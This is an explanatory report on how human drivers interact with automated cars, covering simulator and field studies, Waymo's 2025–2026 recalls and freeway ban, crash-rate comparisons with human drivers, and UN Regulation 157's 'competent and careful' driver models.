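Some studies change how the automated car looks, others how it drives, and people respond to both. SWOV researchers de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij had participants drive a simulated route three times, each with a different share of automated cars. The automated cars looked like all the others but followed more closely and reacted faster. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) reports in its review that the participants' median time headway fell from 2.09 seconds with no automated cars to 1.70 seconds when half the cars were automated and 1.35 seconds when all the others were. At 20 m/s, that reduces the distance to the car ahead from about 42 m to 27 m. Since the participants could not tell the cars apart, they must have been responding to the way the traffic moved,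 perhaps by copying it.

A 2020 field test by X. Zhao and colleagues (not the team that studied left turns in Shanghai) found nearly the reverse. People followed an automated car that was sometimes recognisable and sometimes not. According to the same review, they changed their behaviour only when they could recognise it. Those who believed in the technology followed more closely, and sceptics left a larger gap. An average across equal numbers of both could show no change even though everyone had adapted.

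Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah had participants in a driving simulator follow a car, and separately varied whether it looked automated and whether it drove in an automated or a human style. The researchers then fitted the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to each person's driving. Behind automated cars, people kept a shorter time gap and stopped closer to the car ahead. The time gap and stopping distance are fixed settings in the standard IDM, so testing a planner among IDM cars leaves out drivers who follow it more closely because it is automated.

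Even studies of the same recordings can disagree. Reddy, Raju and colleagues describe two that used Waymo's data. Wen and colleagues found that people followed automated cars at shorter time gaps but with longer times to collision. Chunxi and colleagues found the opposite on both measures. The second study also included cars passing each other, which may explain some of the difference.

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* discusses a 2024 critique by Jiao and colleagues, who argue that some of the apparent adaptation may instead reflect differences between drivers, the different traffic situations that automated cars create, or bias in recordings made from an automated car. For instance, such a car records the driver behind only while that driver is within range of its sensors. A driver who deliberately stays far back may therefore be missing from the data, which would make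 the remaining followers look bolder than drivers in general.

Recordings also can't show whether a driver noticed that the car was automated. Waymo's and Lyft's cars have visible sensors on the roof, but a driver watching for a gap in traffic may not look at them. In Maryland, where the car was covered in large lettering, about 70% of passing drivers never took a long look at it, although a shorter glance may have been enough to read the lettering.

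Drivers' behaviour around automated cars also depends on the place and on how familiar the cars are. Results from Maryland drivers passing an unfamiliar car at motorway speed in 2019 cannot be assumed to hold for San Francisco drivers taking turns with a Waymo car at a stop sign, or vice versa.

### Following the same drivers over time

Most of these studies compare encounters at one point in time, so they don't show how people will behave once automated cars become familiar. Jenness and colleagues expect drivers to adapt and suggest they might begin to avoid the cars or overtake them illegally. Drivers might equally stop staring, or learn which company's cars they can push in front of.

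Chung and colleagues simulated this process with 400 vehicles on a grid. Each vehicle, whether human-driven or automated, could copy the behaviour of a more successful neighbour of its own type. Cooperation rose over time in every scenario, but this result depends on payoffs taken from the lane-change labels and on the assumption that drivers notice which neighbours do well and imitate them. It doesn't show that any real driver has become more cooperative.

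SWOV's researchers followed the same people as the share of automated cars changed, but only over three simulated drives. Waymo's recordings last 20 seconds each and do not identify the other drivers, so researchers cannot tell how many times a driver has encountered an automated car before. Researchers would need to record the same people's driving before automated cars arrive in their city and for months or years afterwards, and ideally also record drivers in a similar city without automated cars.

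Such data would also help show how long simulated traffic stays realistic. People drove the cars that collected nuPlan's recordings, so a traffic model trained on those recordings learns how drivers behave around a human-driven car. A model trained on Waymo's recordings learns how people behaved around Waymo's cars at the time. If drivers' habits or the way the cars drive later changes, the model will keep reproducing the old reactions until it is retrained on newer recordings.

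## Driverless cars that stopped, blocked or misread traffic

The sensors on automated cars record mostly ordinary driving, but passengers, bystanders and regulators have documented cases in which a driverless car stopped for no clear reason, blocked a road or drove on when people were telling it to wait. Only one of the cases below involved a reported collision, so a crash count would leave out nearly all of them.

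### Stops that other people cannot interpret

*The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examines self-driving cars in YouTube videos. It analyses sequences in depth, drawing on 18 hours of footage from 70 videos (University of Copenhagen, 2023). The software in those cars is now more than three years old, so the study is a poor guide to how current systems drive, but it still helps explain why a stop can confuse other people.

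*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes five elements of movement in traffic: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine them to make and accept offers, make requests and show urgency. For example, a driver who wants to let an oncoming car turn might slow early, stop short of the junction and leave a gap. A driver dropping off a passenger indicates, moves to the kerb and stops. Both cars stop, but other drivers can tell what each stop means from the other elements.

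When an automated car stops in the middle of its lane without indicating or leaving an obvious gap for someone, other drivers can't easily tell why. The driver behind may think it has broken down. An oncoming driver who wants to turn may think the car is letting them go first, or may suspect that it has detected a child they can't see.

Stopping seems like the safe choice for driving software because a stationary car can't drive into anything. Brown argues, in an article first published in The Conversation, that self-driving cars tend to stop in the roadway whenever their software detects what seems to be a problem. If another car then hits the stopped car from behind, nuPlan does not count the collision as the stopped car's fault.

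*The Halting Problem* concerned cars, but slower machines also stop in ways that confuse people. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes a cleaning robot in an airport that met a couple and a mother with her child. If the robot had kept moving, it would probably have been out of the way before they arrived, but it halted directly in their path. Both groups stopped abruptly to avoid walking into it and could not tell whether to wait for it or go first.

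This kind of stand-off can happen when a robot follows a simple rule of stopping whenever somebody might enter its path and restarting when the path is clear. A person who stops at the edge of the path might still enter it, so the robot waits for the person while the person waits for the robot. If both start at the same moment, they notice each other and stop again. People usually avoid this by adjusting their speed and direction before they meet. The airport robot stopped and started so erratically that the people around it could not adjust in this way.

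Cars can have the same difficulty at a junction. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, some drivers held back even though the automated car was programmed to let them go first. Brown still regards this as a central problem. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he explains that people show their intentions by driving slowly or quickly, and that computers struggle with this kind of social interaction.

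These are failures of legibility, which collision counts and comfort limits don't measure. A tester could detect them by pausing a simulation just after the car stops and asking people what it will do next, as in the Delft framework. If half expect it to wait and half expect it to go, the stop is hard to interpret, even if the car braked smoothly.

YouTube footage can't show whether such stops happen on one trip in ten or one in ten thousand. People are more likely to post a trip if something odd happened on it, and researchers then choose the most revealing sequences. The 70 videos averaged about 15 minutes, so many probably included long stretches of ordinary driving, but they were not a random sample of the trips these cars made.

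### Blocking the road

In January 2023, six cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, reportedly stood at a San Francisco junction for 20 minutes while traffic came to a standstill. Fortune (2023) cites only one tweet as evidence. The person who posted it said that a friend had filmed the scene and that two of the cars were on the wrong side of the road.

Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at a junction and called the police. This case also rests on one person's account. A witness outside the car can't tell whether its software failed to detect something, lost contact with the company's staff or stopped as a precaution, so neither account shows what kind of failure occurred.

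Most of the delay falls on the people behind the stopped car. Suppose cars arrive in a single lane at a rate of $q$ per minute, the blockage lasts $r$ minutes, and the queue then clears at $s$ cars per minute. The total time lost by the drivers behind is

$$D = \frac{q r^2}{2} \times \frac{s}{s-q}.$$

If six cars arrive each minute and 30 a minute can leave once the road clears, a one-minute blockage causes a total delay of about 4 minutes for the drivers behind. A five-minute blockage causes a total delay of 94 minutes, and a 20-minute blockage causes 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. The last figure is probably too high, because some drivers would turn round or find another route. But total delay still rises much faster than the length of the blockage, and neither nuPlan's score nor BehaviorBench's includes this delay.

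*Argus* (2025), a safety framework for end-to-end driving software, could flag this kind of blocking. It reports a "stalling hazard" when the automated car slows almost to a standstill outside the area covered by a stop signal. This rule would catch a car that halts mid-lane for no reason, but it could also flag one waiting properly in a queue, so a tester would need to check how long the stop lasted and whether the road ahead was free.

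A vehicle parked partly in the lane, such as a delivery truck, is another common reason to stop. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in this situation. The software had no collisions in 252 runs and passed the test. It drove past the parked vehicle without stopping in 84 runs and stopped in the other 168, nearly always more than 5 m away.

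Whether the automated car stopped depended mainly on how far to the side the other vehicle was parked. Each arrangement had the same outcome in all three runs, so a truck parked in the wrong place might stop every car that runs this software, while some human drivers would edge past. Stopping may be right if somebody is coming the other way. The collision count is the same for all 252 runs, so it doesn't distinguish those where the car stopped from those where it didn't. Measuring the delay to traffic behind the car would show which stops mattered.

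Most of the 2025 and 2026 cases described below involve Waymo. The company has expanded to 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and it has to explain its recalls to a public regulator. Its faults may not be typical of other companies' cars.

### Moving off too soon at a school bus

Software designed to keep a car from blocking others can also make it move when it should wait. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for these buses.

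Waymo explains the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall report it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The software has features that prevent the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road.

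A simplified decision rule shows how a change in prediction can have this effect. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that the bus is trying to leave, $C_{\text{block}}$ the cost of holding it up and $C_{\text{pass}}$ the cost of driving past while children may be crossing. Moving is the better choice only if

$$p\,C_{\text{block}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{pass}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{pass}}}{C_{\text{pass}} + C_{\text{block}}}.$$

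If driving past is 99 times as bad as holding up the bus, the car should move only when $p$ is above 0.99. A new prediction method that wrongly raises $p$ from 0.6 to 0.995 will make the car drive past the bus, even though the 99-to-1 weighting hasn't changed.

Waymo fixed the fault by changing the software so that it no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

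Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses mainly because they misjudged what the bus drivers intended. The usual score probably wouldn't penalize this, since a car that drives smoothly past the bus hits nothing and makes good progress. Running the old and new software through the same school-bus scenes could have revealed the problem, provided the scenes included buses that the new method misjudged. Waymo identified the cause only after the software was on the road, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses.

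NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. In November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query to find out whether Waymo's update had failed to fix the problem. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

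The recall addressed one fault, so the later violations may have had other causes. But Waymo had tested the update before releasing it, and those tests evidently did not show everything the cars would do around buses.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars started driving into lanes closed for construction.

| Date in 2026 | Reported entries | Where, if stated |
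|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Included US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 9 November | 3 | – |

The first three rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs closing the slip roads, a perception failure, and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones separating a closed lane from the open lane beside it. Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

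The second explanation involves planning as well as perception. A closed lane often has no moving traffic, so a planner designed mostly to keep away from other vehicles could treat it as the safest part of the road. A human driver understands that the cones mean the lane is off limits, even though it is empty.

nuPlan's score could miss this mistake, because it penalises hitting a traffic cone but not driving between two of them. The map may also still show the closed lane as a place to drive. interPlan includes construction zones, and a tester could use scenes like these with one extra rule, a score of zero for entering the closed area.

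Waymo stopped freeway driving after the May incidents and began updating its software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed how it handled planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help.

Waymo's cars started returning to freeways on 25 June. Public rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

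The remaining rows of the table come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). There were at least 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These totals show that the update did not solve the problem, but they don't show whether it reduced the risk on each trip, because the number of cars and the amount of freeway driving may have changed a lot between the two periods.

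### A police traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding traffic back. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video of the encounter. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) confirmed an incident involving patrol vehicles, but the details of the manoeuvre come mainly from the video.

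Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the police were running a traffic break, in which one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody overtakes. This opens a stretch of empty road ahead, where workers can remove debris or deal with a crash. Hogan recalls being confused by the first one he encountered, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

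There is no sign that tells drivers what to do. They have to work it out from the patrol car's lights and movement, and from the other drivers, who are all staying back. A car driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) would have trouble with this, since it responds only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane. When the patrol car weaves two lanes away, a following IDM car may have nothing directly ahead of it. With the settings used in the nuPlan example, a speed of 15 m/s and a desired speed of 29 m/s (about 65 mph), the formula gives

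$$1.5\left[1 - \left(\frac{15}{29}\right)^4\right] \approx 1.4\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

The car would accelerate into the space that the police were trying to keep clear.

Waymo's software is much more sophisticated than this formula, and the cause of its car's behaviour is uncertain. The software may not have recognised the vehicles as police cars, or it may have recognised them but treated them as slow traffic to overtake. The second would be a failure to understand a signal from people. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but according to the recall report, this improvement applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

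A collision count would miss this failure because the police held the car back and no crash was reported. A score that rewards progress could even favour the car. SIREN-Bench, the benchmark for encounters with emergency vehicles, doesn't test planners. A more useful measure would compare the automated car with the human drivers around it. If twenty drivers stay behind a patrol car and only the automated car tries to pass, the tester should examine the case. Human drivers also break rules together, for instance by speeding, so behaving differently from them doesn't prove that the automated car made a mistake.

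### The freeway ban and the November recalls

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the DMV as calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working. The department cited the three cars near Burlingame on 5 November and similar incidents on 18 May. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the DMV reached this conclusion despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

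By 17 November, Waymo had paused freeway driving in the rest of the country too. It had previously allowed freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its California freeway rides had now been halted twice in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars continued to operate on ordinary streets. California's restriction will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problems.

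Waymo emphasised that the construction-zone encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and later said the same of all 11 entries since 1 October. This is weak evidence that driving into a closed lane is safe. If each entry had an independent probability $c$ of causing a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 would be $(1-c)^{11}$, which stays above 5% until $c$ reaches about 24%. Eleven entries without a collision are therefore compatible with anything from almost no risk to roughly one collision in every four entries. Several cars may also have entered the same closure, which would make the evidence weaker still.

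On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls covering its 4,488 driverless vehicles. One concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes. The company attributed these entries to unusual circumstances, an explanation too general to show whether the cars had failed to recognise the closures or had again given other hazards priority. It switched off freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, which was still unfinished at the end of the month.

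The other recall concerned people directing traffic by hand at junctions. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. According to Rivers, the fault was that cars could fail to stay stopped after a police hand signal. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

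A driver who has seen an officer signal "stop" knows that the instruction still applies if a truck blocks the officer from view. Software that relies only on current sensor data would lose that instruction and might go back to following the traffic lights. This is one possible explanation of the failure, but the published account gives only the sequence of events, not the cause in the software.

This case ended in a collision, so the usual score could have recorded it if the same situation had appeared in a test. But the score would have missed a car that entered the junction early and hit nothing. A better test would hide the officer for different lengths of time and count every run in which the car moved before receiving permission. nuPlan gives planners the positions of surrounding road users, so this test would also need a way to represent a hand signal and how long it applies.

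### One mistake, several cars

The freeway incidents often came in groups. Five Waymo cars entered closures on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three on 5 November. Human drivers can make the same error one after another, especially if they follow the car in front, but cars with identical software are much more likely to, because they may respond to the same arrangement of signs and cones in the same way.

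Suppose 20 cars pass a closure. In the first fleet, each car independently has a 1% chance of driving into it. In the second, the software misinterprets 1% of closures, and all 20 cars make the same mistake whenever it does. The expected number of entries is the same in both cases:

$$20 \times 0.01 = 0.2.$$

An evaluation that reports only the average number of entries per closure would give the two fleets the same score. But the chance that at least seven cars enter the same closure is less than one in a billion for the first fleet and one in a hundred for the second. When this happens in the second fleet, all 20 cars enter, so workers could face a stream of cars instead of one.

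Real cases would fall between these extremes, because each car meets slightly different traffic. The recall figures also don't include the number of Waymo cars that passed the same closures correctly. A tester could measure the effect by running many copies of a planner past the same closure, slightly varying the speed and surrounding traffic, and reporting how many make the mistake. The Autoware tests with a parked vehicle repeated each arrangement three times and always got the same outcome, which suggests this kind of repetition is not unique to Waymo.

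A connected fleet also has an advantage over human drivers, because a report from the first car that enters a closure can keep the others away. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closures in May. In November, it recorded three more entries four days after those near Burlingame. The time between the first mistake and the last would measure how quickly a company can stop its fleet from repeating an error, which a test of a single automated vehicle cannot show.

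## Waymo's crash record and what it leaves out

Nearly all of the stops and blockages described above ended without a reported collision, so they don't show whether a car that confuses other drivers also endangers them. Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that it doesn't have to. By the end of June 2026, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The published figures work out to about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance.

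### How Waymo calculates the reduction

Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. Under a 2021 order, companies must report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone was reportedly injured, whether in its car, in another vehicle or on foot, regardless of fault.

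Waymo's crash record leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was parked in a proper space. Police crash data don't count such vehicles as part of a crash either, so Waymo's record stays comparable with the data on human drivers.

The human crash rate comes from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers adjust this rate by giving more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. They also add an estimate of crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of injury crashes. The method follows earlier papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

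Suppose the police record 3.4 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 0.68 in its suburbs. Human drivers do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so the average for the city is 1.36. An automated fleet does three-quarters of its driving there, so the fair comparison is

$$0.75 \times 3.4 + 0.25 \times 0.68 = 2.72.$$

If the police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, the full human rate is $2.72 / 0.68 = 4.0$. A fleet with 20 injury crashes in 20 million miles has a rate of 1.0, and its reduction is

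$$1 - \frac{1.0}{4.0} = 75\%.$$

Without the adjustment for place, the human rate would be 2.0 and the reduction only 50%.

The correction for unreported crashes has a smaller effect on Waymo's result. Removing it would lower the human crash rate from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. The correction is a national estimate, and people in Waymo's cities may report a larger or smaller share of crashes than average.

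Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record is like that of a single driver, so it should be compared with the second rate. Using the first would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Chance could change the overall figure only slightly. With 183 crashes, and treating the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes instead of an expected 58, a reduction of 95% with a wider interval of about 85% to 99%. These intervals don't cover errors in the adjustments, which could well be larger than the errors due to chance.

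Empty cars also affect the comparison, since a Waymo car on its way to a passenger has nobody inside who could be injured. Jang (2026) studied crashes from every company that reports driverless operation to NHTSA in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of automated cars' crashes and 66% of human drivers' crashes caused an injury. The share was 44% for automated cars with someone inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

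Jang compared how severe crashes were, not how often they happened, so that result does not mean that empty cars explain 42% of Waymo's reduction. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent than expected, without any correction for unreported crashes.

### A second count by the insurers' institute

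Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, accounted for unreported crashes by reducing the automated count rather than raising the human one. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read company descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors.

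The study excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or weren't really crashes. It classified 159 of the remaining 736 as definitely or possibly worth reporting. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

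That is almost exactly the reduction Waymo reports, but the underlying crash rates are very different. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, both less than half the rates on Waymo's page. The gap is widest in San Francisco, where they put the human rate at 1.27 and Waymo puts it at 6.71. Correcting 1.27 for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive.

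The percentage is therefore more trustworthy than either rate. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Both also compare Waymo with all human drivers, including those who are drunk or distracted. Neither measures how safe Waymo's cars were on freeways, from which California later barred them.

### Collisions from behind

The reduction varies a good deal with the type of crash. The table gives Waymo's figures for four of the main types.

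| Type of crash | Injury crashes: expected | Injury crashes: Waymo | Reduction | Airbag crashes: expected | Airbag crashes: Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 241 | 12 | 95% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 23 | 3 | 87% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 57 | 34 | 41% |
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% | 54 | 0 | 100% |

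Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of the expected ones. One would expect such crashes if Waymo's cars braked in ways that drivers behind them could not anticipate, but the figures don't show which car ran into the other.

Teoh and colleagues separated crashes in which a Waymo car hit the car ahead from those in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars hit the car ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers hit Waymo cars from behind 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate. Because there were so few crashes, the confidence interval for the 40% figure runs from 65% fewer to 3% more.

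Waymo's larger record suggests an even smaller difference. If its 88 front-to-rear injury crashes divide in the same proportion, another driver hit the Waymo car in about 76 of them. Half the cars in two-vehicle rear-end crashes between human drivers are hit from behind, so about 85 of the expected 169 would be cars hit from behind. The reduction would then be around 10%, which could easily be chance. This estimate is rough because the proportion comes from earlier years and includes crashes without injuries.

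The small reduction in crashes where a Waymo is hit from behind means that nearly all of Waymo's advantage in rear-end crashes comes from not hitting others. It doesn't prove that Waymo's cars brake strangely, because a driver looking at a phone will hit a well-driven car as readily as a badly driven one, and the car in front can often do little to avoid it.

Jang found the same imbalance across all the companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang uses the number of times a car gets hit to estimate its exposure to traffic, and abrupt braking would distort that estimate. Suppose a fleet hits other cars twice and other drivers hit it 10 times, for a ratio of 0.2. If the fleet starts braking abruptly and other drivers hit it 20 times, the ratio falls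 to 0.1, which looks like an improvement.

Jang argues that the data show no sign of this distortion, because the automated cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak evidence, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, and a stationary car may have stopped gently or suddenly.

### Why fault doesn't settle the matter

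In a rear-end crash, the law usually blames the driver behind for not leaving enough room to stop, whether or not the car in front had a good reason to brake. Suppose an automated car brakes at 5 m/s² for a red light that everyone can see, and later brakes just as hard for a plastic bag that its software has mistaken for an obstacle. A driver who runs into it would probably be at fault both times, but only the second stop was hard to anticipate.

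Teoh and colleagues recorded which vehicle hit the other separately from which one contributed most to the crash. Of 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes involving automated cars from all companies, the automated car hit the other vehicle in three, but the researchers judged that it was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven. In at least four of those seven, another vehicle had hit the automated car. The researchers relied on descriptions written by the companies, which may not mention an unnecessary stop.

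Waymo's 82% figure counts every crash, regardless of fault. Waymo also cites an insurance study of 25 million miles, in which claims for injuries to other people were 92% lower than for human drivers overall. That figure depends on fault, because insurers pay such claims mainly when their own customer is liable. A crash blamed on the driver behind the Waymo car would seldom count.

A comparison with human drivers would be more useful than a ruling on fault. Researchers could match automated and human-driven cars by road, speed and traffic, then split the rate of collisions from behind into two parts:

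$$\text{collisions per million miles} = h \times c,$$

where $h$ is the number of times the car brakes hard per million miles and $c$ is the share of those occasions on which the driver behind hits it. (This leaves aside collisions with cars that were braking gently or already stationary.)

If a human-driven car brakes hard 500 times per million miles and one time in 1,000 ends in a collision, it has 0.5 collisions per million miles. An automated car that brakes hard 1,000 times over the same distance, with a collision one time in 2,000, has the same rate. Its chance of a collision each time it brakes hard might be lower because drivers have learned to stay further back. A crash table would show the same rate for both cars, though the automated car makes the people behind it brake hard about twice as often.

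### Do crash rates suffice?

One view is that crash data already include the effects of interaction with other drivers. If those drivers couldn't tell what an automated car was about to do, some of them would hit it, so a low crash rate shows that this seldom happens. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues similarly in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that the technology should be judged by data from millions of miles, "not by overreactions caused by a single viral video". Waymo applies the argument to unexpected stops, saying that if a car stops in the road and somebody hits it, the crash counts.

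The figures for junctions strongly support this view. Drivers there have to work out who goes first, so misunderstandings should be common and harmful, yet Waymo had 15 injury crashes instead of the expected 404. Jang also found that turns across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers, between 23% and 46% as large. A language model sorted the crashes into types from the companies' descriptions, but its errors could explain the whole difference only if it missed more than half of these turns.

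The opposing view is that much of what other drivers put up with never results in a crash. This is plainly true of the delay caused by a blocked lane and of the extra attention that drivers in the Delft experiment gave to the automated car.

Waymo's cars could have a low crash rate and still often force other drivers to brake hard. Suppose they did so 1,000 times per million miles, and one time in 10,000 ended in an injury. Over Waymo's whole record, that would be about 271,000 episodes of hard braking, but it would add only 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Without that braking, the reduction in its injury crash rate would have been about 85% instead of 82%.

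Companies may have to report a crash among other vehicles if their car allegedly contributed to it, even if nothing touched the car. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and hits someone in the next lane, Waymo might report that crash, but its comparison with human drivers would leave it out. The police data also leave out human drivers who cause crashes without being touched, so the omission favours neither side unless automated cars cause such crashes more often, and the 82% figure doesn't show whether they do.

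The crash record shows fairly well how dangerous Waymo's vehicles are, at least on ordinary streets, but it gives almost no information about delay or strain. Whether delay and strain matter much beside about 841 fewer injury crashes depends on how common they are.

### Counts that would help

Minor collisions could have provided some of the missing information. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Such collisions cause little harm, but a cluster of them could reveal a manoeuvre that other drivers keep misreading.

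NHTSA has since narrowed what companies must report. Its order originally covered any physical contact, but a revision that took effect on 16 June 2025 set a minimum for property damage, close to the thresholds for police reports. Teoh and colleagues welcome the change because it makes comparison with human drivers easier. They had judged 78% of the crashes they examined too minor for a reasonable person to report. The change also removes some of the most common evidence for studying how automated vehicles interact with human drivers.

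Hard braking by the driver behind would be a better measure than minor collisions. A company could count each time a following driver brakes at more than 4 m/s² within a few seconds of the company's car braking, merging or turning. Waymo's cars already track the vehicles around them, so they could count the same events between pairs of human drivers nearby. That would give a human rate from the same streets and sensors, although drivers may behave slightly differently near a Waymo car.

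Blocked lanes are simpler to count. If a fleet drives 2 million miles in a week and its cars block lanes 40 times for an average of six minutes, it blocks lanes for 120 minutes per million miles. Delivery vans and broken-down cars block lanes too, so this figure also needs a comparable one for human-driven vehicles. Recording how many vehicles were waiting would distinguish a blockage on an empty side street from one on a main road at rush hour.

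Waymo's downloadable files cover miles, crashes and human benchmarks, but not counts of hard braking or blocked lanes. Crash reports filed under the federal order don't include those counts either, and no national rule in the United States requires companies to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies released little or no mileage. They recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and place. Those figures would also make it possible to calculate hard braking and blocked lanes per million miles for every fleet.

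## Approval rules and the "competent and careful" driver

Waymo's crash record took years of driving on public roads to build. Regulators have to judge a new system before it has such a record, and they often use a good human driver as the standard. Applying that standard requires specifying what the driver would do in a particular situation.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, Level 3 software that drives a car along a motorway lane. Annex 3 contains two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver. Testers can apply them to situations where another car cuts in, the car ahead moves away and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes unexpectedly.

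If a driver model avoids a crash in simulation, testers can treat that crash as preventable and expect the automated car to avoid it too. Otherwise, they can treat it as unpreventable. The models are only guidance, but they help determine which crashes count against an automated car.

### How the two models respond to a cut-in

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe both models. The first uses fixed thresholds:

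1. A car in the next lane can drift up to 0.375 m from the centre of its lane without causing any response.
2. When it drifts further, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to get ready to brake.
3. The model then brakes if time to collision (TTC) is below two seconds. Otherwise, it waits until TTC falls that low.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

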